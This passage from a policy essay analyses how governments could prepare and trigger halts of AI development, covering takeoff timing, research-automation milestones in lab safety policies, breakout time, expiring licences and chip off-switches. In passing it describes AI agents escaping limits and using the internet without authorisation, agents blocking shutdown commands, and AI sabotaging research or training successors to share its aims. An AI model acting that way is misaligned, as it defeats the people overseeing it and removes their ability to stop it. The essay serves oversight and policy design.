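The 55-day and 7-day detection lags apply to an incident, such as agents escaping their limits. Gradual acceleration takes longer to detect, perhaps until month 8 in the worked example. If an unprepared government then needed 11 weeks for a study like METR's, 18 days to pass a law and three weeks to enforce it, it would stop the work just before month 12, with software about 12 times as good as at full automation. A prepared government with weekly figures would stop it at about month 9, with software about five times as good. Preparation more than halves the final level, but in both cases most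 of the time passes before the acceleration shows up in the data.

### Does readiness help only when progress is slow?

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still see little point in preparing a halt. On this view, if a takeoff lasts days, even a prepared halt comes too late. If progress is slow and continuous, a halt can work, but a government has time to build one once the danger is clear.

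The sceptic is right about takeoffs that last days, at least if nobody orders the halt before the takeoff begins. The sceptic's argument about slow takeoffs is weaker, because some of the preparation takes years however slowly AI improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that countries can take years to negotiate treaties or set up institutions, and that even superintelligent help might not speed this up much. Scher and colleagues don't expect countries to adopt their draft treaty soon, so they propose building up to it in stages. Secure features inside chips could take three to seven years to develop and fit. A government that started this work in the first year of a six-year takeoff might only just finish. The sceptic has a better case about a simple national halt, which would need far less time.

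A government also wouldn't know that it was in a slow takeoff. In the growth model, a takeoff that reaches ten times the original pace in 17 months begins with a doubling of 4.5 months, and so does an automated research programme that fades because r is only 0.6. The difference appears in the next doubling, which takes 3.4 months in the takeoff and 5.9 months in the programme that fades. Measurement errors would hide the difference for longer. A government that waited to find out would lose several months, and would regret the delay only if the takeoff was fast.

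Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion, arguing that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Their suggestions include working out with data centre operators how to pause particular research workloads, writing emergency plans for a loss of control, and running war games. They warn that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish and would come too late if work on them began only once the dangerous capabilities existed.

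The sceptic's argument also leaves out takeoffs lasting weeks or months. Readiness helps most in a four-month takeoff, which isn't far-fetched. Forethought estimates a 40% chance of three years' progress in less than four months. That estimate concerns the amount of progress, not the time until a halt stops working, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that only very fast and very slow takeoffs matter.

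In a takeoff of this length, a quicker reaction would also leave more time to think. A government that could carry out a halt in 31 days might spend two or three weeks checking the evidence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations and believed that the Americans would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

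A late halt may still limit the damage. In the worked example, a reaction that starts at month 14 leaves software about a seventh as good if it takes one month instead of three. Forethought uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to describe a very large takeoff, which might begin with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, and end with 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. Stopping partway would leave people facing fewer and less capable systems.

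This reply fails if AI has already taken control of the machines the halt is meant to stop. A late halt could also do harm if it took away tools people were using to defend themselves. In cybersecurity, as Chan and colleagues point out, attackers and defenders could both move at the speed of AI, and a halt wouldn't stop AI copies that had already escaped.

### Building the brakes and using them early

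A government could use a prepared halt before a takeoff begins, when taking a month or even three to react would do little harm. A halt could help against a takeoff that lasts days only if the government used it beforehand.

In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, argues for "building the brakes", meaning gaining the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He starts from the premise that making AI safe takes time. Some people accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it slows AI development, yet they oppose slowing down. He thinks their position amounts to planning to die in those scenarios.

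Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI transforms more of people's lives and direct evidence of the dangers builds up, so he doesn't think today's politics settles what will be possible. If he is right, governments may suddenly want a halt, and would then have to use whatever tools already existed. Malo Bourgon of MIRI similarly told Canadian members of parliament that the will to stop frontier development certainly didn't exist yet, but that countries needed to build the capability so that they would have the option, according to openparliament.ca.

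Early use could also be milder than a full stop. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose thresholds for automated research that poses severe risks in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is more ambitious. It presents, as a recommendation rather than a prediction, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

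Whether an early halt is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay does. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations get. By the same reasoning, a three-month halt would have to lower it by 0.025 to 0.25 points.

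Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. A 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom is less favourable to delay. It counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that 2.5% of them would otherwise die each year. Carlsmith considers that figure too high, but even if it is right, a three-month halt would need to lower the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. Both calculations depend on how fast the risk falls during the delay, not how high it is at the start, so a halt with no useful safety work would fail the test however dangerous AI was.

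Carlsmith also lists ways in which restraint could backfire. It could concentrate power, especially if countries merged their AI projects or one country enforced the rules by military force. It could let authoritarian states catch up. A badly run attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, and a long one would leave the world exposed to other dangers, which might be growing. He still favours building the capacity to halt, but thinks these harms could outweigh the benefits of a particular halt even while considerable risk from AI remained. This is a reason to keep the decision to halt separate from the decision to prepare.

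### Making the takeoff longer

Governments could also try to increase the time available. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways. The leading country could build up a large lead and then use it to slow down during what would be the fastest period. Regulations that make sense anyway, such as mandatory testing before deployment, could reduce the peak speed, though they would probably need international agreement to work. The third and most surprising suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion earlier.

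The reasoning is that faster work on algorithms now would use up some of the possible improvements before AI took over the research. The feedback loop would then produce fewer improvements before the shortage of chips slowed it down, and the changes would be spread over a longer period. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists a similar idea among common arguments against slowing down, which is that speeding up progress now might force later progress to be slower.

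The growth model gives this some support, because the restart problem also works in reverse. A company that reached full automation a year earlier would have roughly a third as many chips. If λ, which measures the effect of a larger workforce, is 1.40, the company's software would improve a fifth as fast. If its stock of chips then stayed fixed, the 17-month takeoff would last more than seven years. If λ is 0.3, the takeoff would last only about 40% longer than 17 months. Both figures are upper limits, because the company would keep adding chips.

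Starting early leaves a year less to prepare a standby halt. If a government could use that year to cut its reaction time from ten months to one, it would be giving up a sure benefit for a longer takeoff that might not happen. Starting early makes more sense for a country that isn't going to prepare anyway. Starting early also brings forward every danger that comes with automated research, and nobody can undo it if the estimate of λ turns out to be wrong.

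### What the option is worth

The value of readiness depends on how likely each kind of takeoff is. The next table assumes that a dangerous takeoff happens and that a halt is needed. Its probabilities loosely follow Forethought's, but the success rates are invented for illustration.

| Length of takeoff | Probability | Unprepared halt works | Prepared halt works | Gain × probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
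| Days | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0.3 |
| A few months | 35% | 10% | 50% | 14 |
| About 17 months | 20% | 40% | 70% | 6 |
| Several years | 40% | 75% | 85% | 4 |
| All cases | 100% | 42% | 66% | 24 |

Preparation raises the chance of a successful halt by 24 percentage points, and more than half of that gain comes from takeoffs lasting a few months. If the chance of a dangerous takeoff is 10%, preparation lowers the overall risk of a failed halt by about 2.4 percentage points.

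The gain from preparation disappears only if a sceptic rejects several assumptions at once. If half the probability goes to takeoffs of days and half to takeoffs of several years, with the success rates unchanged, preparation still adds 7.5 points. To reach zero, the sceptic must also assume that preparation makes no difference in either case. A more damaging possibility is that halts stop working very early in a takeoff. If a prepared halt did no better than an unprepared one in takeoffs of a few months, the gain would fall from 24 points to 10.

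Preparing a halt could also do harm if developers and governments took more risks because they believed they could always stop. In this example, if those risks raised the chance of a dangerous takeoff from 10% to more than 17%, the world would be worse off with the halt than without it. An untested halt is the most likely to encourage such risks, because people would rely on a reaction time that nobody had measured.

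The power to stop AI development could also be misused. If it raised the chance of an equally bad outcome, such as a permanent seizure of power, by more than 2.4 percentage points, that harm would outweigh the benefit. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow research at every company except one it favoured.

Apart from these two dangers, preparation has fairly few drawbacks. Fist and colleagues describe their 23 recommendations as "low-regret", and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that commitments which take effect only under agreed conditions needn't slow AI development until those conditions arise. They compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison fits spending on auditors, drills and legal drafting. It is less apt for the power to stop a whole industry, which, unlike an insurance policy, could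 be used to harm others.

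## Stopping at research-automation milestones before danger is seen

A milestone halt starts when AI research reaches an agreed level of automation, whether or not anyone has seen anything go wrong. A government or a group of companies decides beforehand what the level is, who measures it and which work has to stop. Once measured automation reaches that level, the halt takes effect without a debate about how dangerous the situation is.

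If a milestone triggers the halt, the detection lag shrinks to the time between readings, and the decision lag shrinks to the time needed for a signature. With weekly readings, a day for the signature and three weeks for enforcement, a national halt would take 29 days, only two fewer than estimated for a prepared halt that responds to an incident. It would save much more time compared with a halt that responds to gradual acceleration, which evaluators might not recognise until the eighth month of a 17-month takeoff. A milestone can also come before full automation, when software would improve by less than one doubling during a three-month delay.

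Enforcement could be quicker too, because data centre staff and auditors would see the readings rise and could prepare. But companies could use the same warning to finish a large training run or stockpile training data.

Detecting research-automation milestones depends on data that companies mostly keep private. The Institute for Progress recommends that companies publish information on trends and risks in research automation, and that Congress pass laws to increase transparency. An automatic halt would need such data every week, in a form that outsiders could check.

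### Choosing the milestone

**Automated Coder** is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The AI Futures Project is confident that companies should slow down aggressively from roughly this point. The milestone is early enough to be useful because it comes before research is fully automated.

Companies don't actually have to choose between giving up AI and giving up their human engineers, so an evaluator would have to ask managers which they would choose. The managers would know that one answer would stop their work. A trial would provide better evidence. For a few weeks, some teams could work without AI and others without human engineers, and the evaluator could compare the results. But a company could influence the outcome by choosing which teams took part.

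Forecasts of when the milestone will arrive have changed a lot, which is a reason to tie a halt to the milestone rather than to a date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had. About three months later, one member's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project.

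**Share of research.** A halt could start when AI does half of a company's research without close supervision. Anthropic's figure for August 2026 was 26%, but OpenAI uses a different measure. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents do three days' work for every day worked by a human researcher. If a day of agent work is worth as much as a day of human work, AI does 75% of the work there. A 50% threshold would then have stopped OpenAI but not Anthropic, though the difference may come mostly from how the two companies count.

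Companies currently present these figures as achievements. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached a research-automation milestone of its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). If the same figures could stop a company's work, the company would want them to be low. To lower them, it could, for example, have an employee approve each step an agent takes and count the work as closely supervised.

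This milestone could also arrive without AI progress speeding up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated research, but find it less clear how that automation would affect the pace of AI progress.

**Task length.** METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes a halt when the time horizon passes two months, about how long a good researcher takes to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its author concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, but wants a concrete commitment that someone other than the developer can check.

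In November 2026 METR put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At 167 working hours a month, two months of work is 334 hours, which is 3.6 doublings away. If the trend continued, models would reach that threshold in about 13 months, around the end of 2027. If the rule counted every hour of two calendar months, the threshold would be 1,440 hours, and models would reach it in about 21 months. The rule would have to specify which hours count.

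This threshold is hard to test in practice because an evaluator needs tasks that take people two months, and needs to know how long people really take on them. Such a test is slow to build, so work on it has to start well before models approach the threshold. The evaluator also needs access to unreleased models, because a company could otherwise pass the threshold with a model that nobody outside the company had tested.

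Research speed-up is the milestone closest to the danger, because a takeoff consists of research getting faster. It is also the hardest to measure, because evaluators have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. Two companies have still built thresholds of this kind into their safety policies.

### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically.

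For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities progressing at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. This pace must also be twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

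Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, so making researchers twice as productive wouldn't count. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, Anthropic would need to see an 81-fold improvement in that time.

METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is 1.9, just below the threshold, but its interval extends well above the threshold. A halt that depended on this number would already be in dispute.

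Under the July version, Anthropic also won't consider the threshold crossed if the overall rate of progress is constant or falling, even if AI is making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress and the rate would have been far lower without it. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of a runaway process, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the research without crossing the threshold.

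Crossing the threshold doesn't stop anything by itself. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development centrally and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings with outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

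Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with a model past the threshold can make such an argument, and Anthropic would delay until its own safety measures were as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that does not shorten the decision lag.

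### What OpenAI's threshold requires

OpenAI has made a firmer promise with a later trigger. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a committee of safety leaders recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

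OpenAI classes a model as Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist. A model is also Critical if AI produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

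A fivefold speed-up sustained for six months would produce two and a half years of progress. Counting the run-up, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* puts the total at about three years of progress before the halt. In the worked example of a 17-month takeoff, research reaches five times its original pace at about month 15. The six months would end at month 21, but software in the model becomes infinitely good before month 19. If the original pace were that of 2024, OpenAI's signal would therefore come after the takeoff was over. Anthropic's doubling would come at about month 9.

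The other route to Critical, a superhuman research scientist, could come sooner, but the framework gives no test for it. It also doesn't define a generation of improvement or "several months". Another objection in the post is that OpenAI judges the matter alone. For its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI used outside evaluators for biological and cybersecurity risks but none for self-improvement. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

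OpenAI has declared a model Critical for cybersecurity, though not for self-improvement, and its response gives some idea of what would follow a self-improvement declaration. In the summer of 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model, Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold and was preparing to release it with stronger safeguards.

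OpenAI stopped a costly training run before it was certain, which is better than many critics of voluntary policies would have predicted. But the threshold served as a check before release. A halt meant to give society time to react would need a minimum length, or restart conditions that someone other than the developer controls.

OpenAI now wants industry-wide thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it throughout training with little compute, so it suits a trigger that needs constant measurement. But many recent gains have come from training after the text-prediction stage, so perplexity could miss much of a model's research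 ability. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, and has not specified the first threshold or how to pass the check.

| Milestone | Clarity | When it would come | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Rests on a hypothetical choice | Before full automation | Claim that human engineers are still indispensable |
| AI does half of research without close supervision | Depends on what counts as supervision | Before full automation | Have staff approve each step |
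| Two-month time horizon | Good, once someone defines a month | About the end of 2027 on METR's trend | Withhold the best internal model |
| Doubled pace of progress (Anthropic) | Needs an estimate of progress without AI | Possibly very soon | Choose a favourable baseline |
| Fivefold pace for several months (OpenAI) | Key terms undefined | Probably too late | Dispute what counts as a generation |

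A combination of these measures would be harder to game than any one alone. An outside evaluator could start a halt when the time horizon and the share of research both passed set levels, and use the speed-up as a check. Anthropic's policy raises the possibility of earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding measures. For example, weekly reporting could begin at the first threshold and a full halt at a later one.

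### Breakout time

Another way to set the level is to start with the time a halt needs and work backwards. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers did this. It limited Iran's enriched uranium and the machines that produce it, so that Iran would need at least a year to obtain a bomb if it broke the agreement. This interval, called the breakout time, would give inspectors and governments time to notice and respond.

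The same rule for AI would cap capability far enough below the dangerous level that others would have time to stop a determined group before it closed the gap. Even a harmless model could therefore be too advanced to permit, because it would help a rogue group build a dangerous one too quickly.

A proposal from September 2026 recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years. It counts AI as dangerous once the AI can improve itself without human help or make attacks with biological weapons possible. The author wants a larger margin than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. Better AI speeds up the research that remains, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up production of the other half. The author wants to be confident of at least one real year, so that slow institutions have time to act, and would much rather aim for three years and get one than aim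 for one and get four months.

A single discovery could also use up most of the margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

Suppose it takes six months to find a hidden project, two weeks for governments to agree on a response and three weeks to shut the project down. The reaction time is then about seven months. If estimates of breakout time can be three times too long, the target breakout time has to be 21 months.

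Suppose also that a capable group would take three months to complete the last step before dangerous AI, and that each step takes 76% as long as the one before, as in the worked example of a takeoff.

| Steps between the permitted level and danger | Breakout time (months) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 5 | 28 |

The permitted level would have to be five steps below danger, because stopping four steps below would leave only 19 months. Stopping one step below would leave three months.

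The level would also have to change with circumstances. If someone published a method worth one step, the breakout time would fall from 28 months to 19. Governments could then withdraw the most advanced permitted models, or reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. Halving a group's chips would lengthen its breakout time from 19 months to about 23 if λ, the effect of a larger research effort, were 0.3, and would lengthen it much more if λ were 1.40.

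This rule is hard to apply now because AI may already have passed the permitted level. The proposal's author thinks fully self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, so a two-to-three-year breakout time would require rolling back existing capabilities. The author's instinct is to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Companies would resist this far more strongly than a stop on new training. Destroying the weights also wouldn't set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders.

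The Iran deal collapsed. The proposal's author blames political pressures that had little to do with the deal's design, which is fair, but a breakout rule still needs governments to enforce it for years. For a short halt, the rule is mainly useful for testing the chosen milestone. A government can check whether the time remaining before danger, divided by a generous allowance for error, is still longer than the time it needs to react.

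### Only models at least nine months old

A softer rule would let companies keep training and selling new models but delay their use in AI research. Under the AI Futures Project's version, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist with such research. The public would therefore probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, the reverse of what happens now. The rule would also delay when AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

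The rule matters most in a fast takeoff. If software improves several-fold in nine months, the company has to do its research with far weaker AI than it has built. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one, so the company loses little. According to the project, people who doubt that a rapid takeoff will happen might therefore accept the rule, since they should expect it to have little effect.

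Adding a nine-month delay to the growth equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose software doubles every 4.5 months until the first model capable of full automation is old enough to use. With the values of λ and β from the worked example, progress is about 1.3 times as fast nine months later and 1.7 times as fast after 18 months. Without the delay, it is ten times as fast after 17 months. If r is only about 0.6, progress slows with or without the rule.

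In its own modelling, the AI Futures Project compares the nine-month rule with one that reserves most of a company's computing power for customers and safety research. Modelled progress under the nine-month rule is faster at lower levels of capability and slower at higher ones, which is better if most of the danger comes late.

Auditors would have to recognise AI research, which the project thinks they could do with some practice. The project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but only if companies couldn't abuse them. Companies might also get more out of old models by giving them better tools or running them more efficiently, which would weaken the delay.

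A bigger problem is a rival the rule doesn't cover. If Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, their newest models are better than American models from nine months ago. They could then do research with better AI than American companies are allowed to use, though with fewer chips. A shorter delay would avoid this but would also slow a takeoff less. The rule is therefore much easier to defend as part of an agreement between the two countries.

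### The case against stopping early

Stopping at a milestone gives up some progress before anyone has seen the danger, and supporters of slowing AI disagree about how early that is worthwhile. One writer of the AI 2040 scenario argues that how long a slowdown lasts matters less than what people do with it. Making superintelligence safe might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed. Capable AI could do much of this work quickly, so a year with strong models could be worth more than several years with weak ones.

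Safety research on weak models may also not transfer to strong ones. If the world had paused AI development before the transformer, most of what researchers learned during the pause might not have applied to transformers.

A badly run early slowdown could leave the world worse off than no slowdown. It could use up political support and the leading country's advantage while unused chips piled up, making the later takeoff faster. The same writer personally estimates that the chance of a great future is 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% if the slowdown is a uniform limit on computing power with no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The uniform limit is still better than no slowdown in these estimates, though the writer doesn't think it reliably would be. The writer also cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking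 down or seriously degrading within ten years.

Waiting for a threshold may also be easier politically. A rule against building AI once it becomes dangerous would not require anyone to give up what they are doing today, and support for it should grow as evidence of danger accumulates.

These objections apply more to long slowdowns than to a standby halt of a few weeks or months, which would use up less support and let fewer chips accumulate. They are also weaker against stopping at Automated Coder, when AI would already be capable enough to help with a lot of safety research. The AI Futures Project is confident about slowing down at that milestone. Some members think aggressive slowing would be clearly good now, while others expect it to be neutral or weakly good. All of them want companies to start practising a moderate slowdown immediately.

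### The case against waiting

MIRI would stop much earlier. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause because nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, so limits should be conservative. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some existing models had already passed. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as many. The size of a planned run, unlike a measure of automation, is known before the model exists.

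More importantly, they argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. If an existing model can do serious harm or automate much of AI research just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive inspection of ordinary data centres. Waiting also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities.

Existing models already do a good deal of AI research, so even stopping now would require controlling inference, but waiting until the Automated Coder milestone would make the problem worse.

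Companies may also pass the milestone before anyone agrees that they have. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason not to wait, because AI may have reached more dangerous milestones by the time there is a consensus. In its example of an 18-month takeoff, a six-month argument about whether a company had reached Automated Coder would use up a third of the time.

Anthropic's experience suggests that such an argument is likely. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to automate entry-level research. But it wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. It clarified the definition of doubled progress in April and revised the threshold again in July, conceding that the start of dramatic self-improvement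 had "proven difficult to operationalize". Each change may have been an improvement, but a company can't bind itself with a threshold that it keeps revising as its models get closer to crossing it.

A law or contract could shorten the argument over a milestone by defining it and letting an outside evaluator decide when it has been passed. The evaluator could also treat a milestone as passed once nobody could rule it out, as OpenAI did with Astra. By that standard, a halt tied to entry-level research might have started soon after February 2026, and one tied to doubled progress could have started in November, when METR published its estimate.

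## Permissions that lapse unless renewed

Under most plans for a halt, frontier work continues until someone orders it to stop. Under a default-off permission, a company may train frontier models or run automated AI research only while it holds a current authorisation. If that authorisation runs out while officials are still disagreeing or reading the evidence, the work has to stop.

OpenAI adopted a small version of this rule after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This stops a dangerous test from continuing just because staff are slow to decide, but it can still continue if they decide wrongly, as happened after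 the alert of 27 June 2026.

### A licence from a regulator

In the legal form, a statute bans frontier training and automated AI research without a licence, and every licence has an expiry date. Earlier proposals contain many of the parts. Al Ramiah and colleagues include licensing in their design for a global pause button. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Barnett and colleagues assess, combines licences above set levels of computing power with mandatory safety justifications. A renewal could work like this:

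1. A few days before expiry, the company submits evidence that it has met the licence's conditions. Auditors inside the company send the regulator their own figures separately.
2. The regulator's staff compare the evidence with conditions published in advance. Chan and colleagues suggest some that would fit, including robust monitoring of automated research and a limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period.
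3. An official renews the licence, renews it with extra conditions, or refuses.
4. If nobody has signed a renewal by the time of expiry, the company stops its training runs and research agents. Customers keep access to released models.
5. The company can apply again whenever it likes, but the work stays stopped until an official signs.

In the United States, the fourth step would need an explicit exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that law, a federal licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency is still considering a timely renewal application. This protects businesses from slow officials, but here it would let a company continue for as long as the regulator took to decide.

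An expiring licence also shifts the burden of proof from officials to the company, which has most of the data. Under an ordinary emergency power, officials have to show that there is a danger before they can stop a company, whereas a company that wants to keep its licence has to show that its work is safe enough.

The Hugging Face incident shows how this might help. OpenAI's staff needed 55 days to understand what their agents were doing, and two-week licences would have come up for renewal at least three times in that period. If each application had to list every unauthorised use of the internet and every serious alert, someone at OpenAI would have had to put the May observations and the June alert in the same document, though a reviewer might still have judged them harmless.

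### A licence that the chip checks

In the technical form, a chip stops working unless it receives a fresh signed authorisation. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed "operating licenses" for the chips in AI data centres. A security module on each chip would need a periodically renewed key from the manufacturer or a regulator, much as some software needs a current product licence. CNAS mainly had in mind enforcing export controls, for example against a buyer who had obtained chips illegally. But it also pointed out that governments needn't use the feature as soon as it is installed. That would suit a standby halt, since an authority could renew every licence automatically in ordinary times and stop renewing in an emergency.

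Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It relies on expiry because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some simple but essential function, such as routing data. A block goes through this cycle:

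1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it does no work.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner sends it to the authority.
3. The authority signs the nonce with a secret key and returns the result, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up.
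5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives a new licence.

An owner can't reuse an old licence, because each licence works with only one random number. To unlock the chip by force, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

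When a legal licence lapses, people still have to carry out the stop, which could take from three days to three weeks in one country. With daily chip licences, the work would end within about a day, without the operator's help. If AI agents had taken over a data centre's software and were blocking shutdown commands, the machines would still stop when their current licences ran out, unless the agents could get more signed. Chip licences could keep a halt workable for longer after people began to lose control.

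The allowance in Petrie's design is measured in operations rather than days, so a heavily used chip exhausts its licence sooner. But better software gets more research out of the same number of operations. To keep the amount of research per licence steady, the authority would have to halve the allowance each time better software doubled the research done per operation.

### What exists at the end of 2026

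AI chips now in use don't have time-limited operating licences, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The closest product is probably Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Parameter, a finance site, described Nvidia's tracking software as voluntary and said it gave outsiders no means to intervene. Nvidia has since required "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. This can help to expose smuggling, but it doesn't switch the chips off.

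The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, has the same limit. It would require verifying the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft does not mandate kill switches, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves the question of slowing chips for a later study.

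Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and cosponsors the act, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to also stop improperly licensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

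Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the act's tracking measures, which Nvidia's trade association had called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". His account is encouraging about tracking, but it is weak evidence that the off-switch in his next bill is feasible, because an off-switch that resists a determined owner is much harder to build. The Senate is considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for its annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed tighter restrictions on chip sales to China for the same package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

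The technology isn't close to ready either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes built-in off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and Ansari allows another four years for the chips to become widespread enough. A programme that began in January 2027 would then finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for Automated Coder all fall earlier, between 2027 and 2030.

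It would be quicker to update the software on security hardware that some chips already have. Petrie had earlier proposed this as the fastest route, but warns that a skilled attacker with physical access could defeat it by attacking a single weak point. Chips without suitable firmware can't be upgraded, so they would stay outside the system for as long as they were in use.

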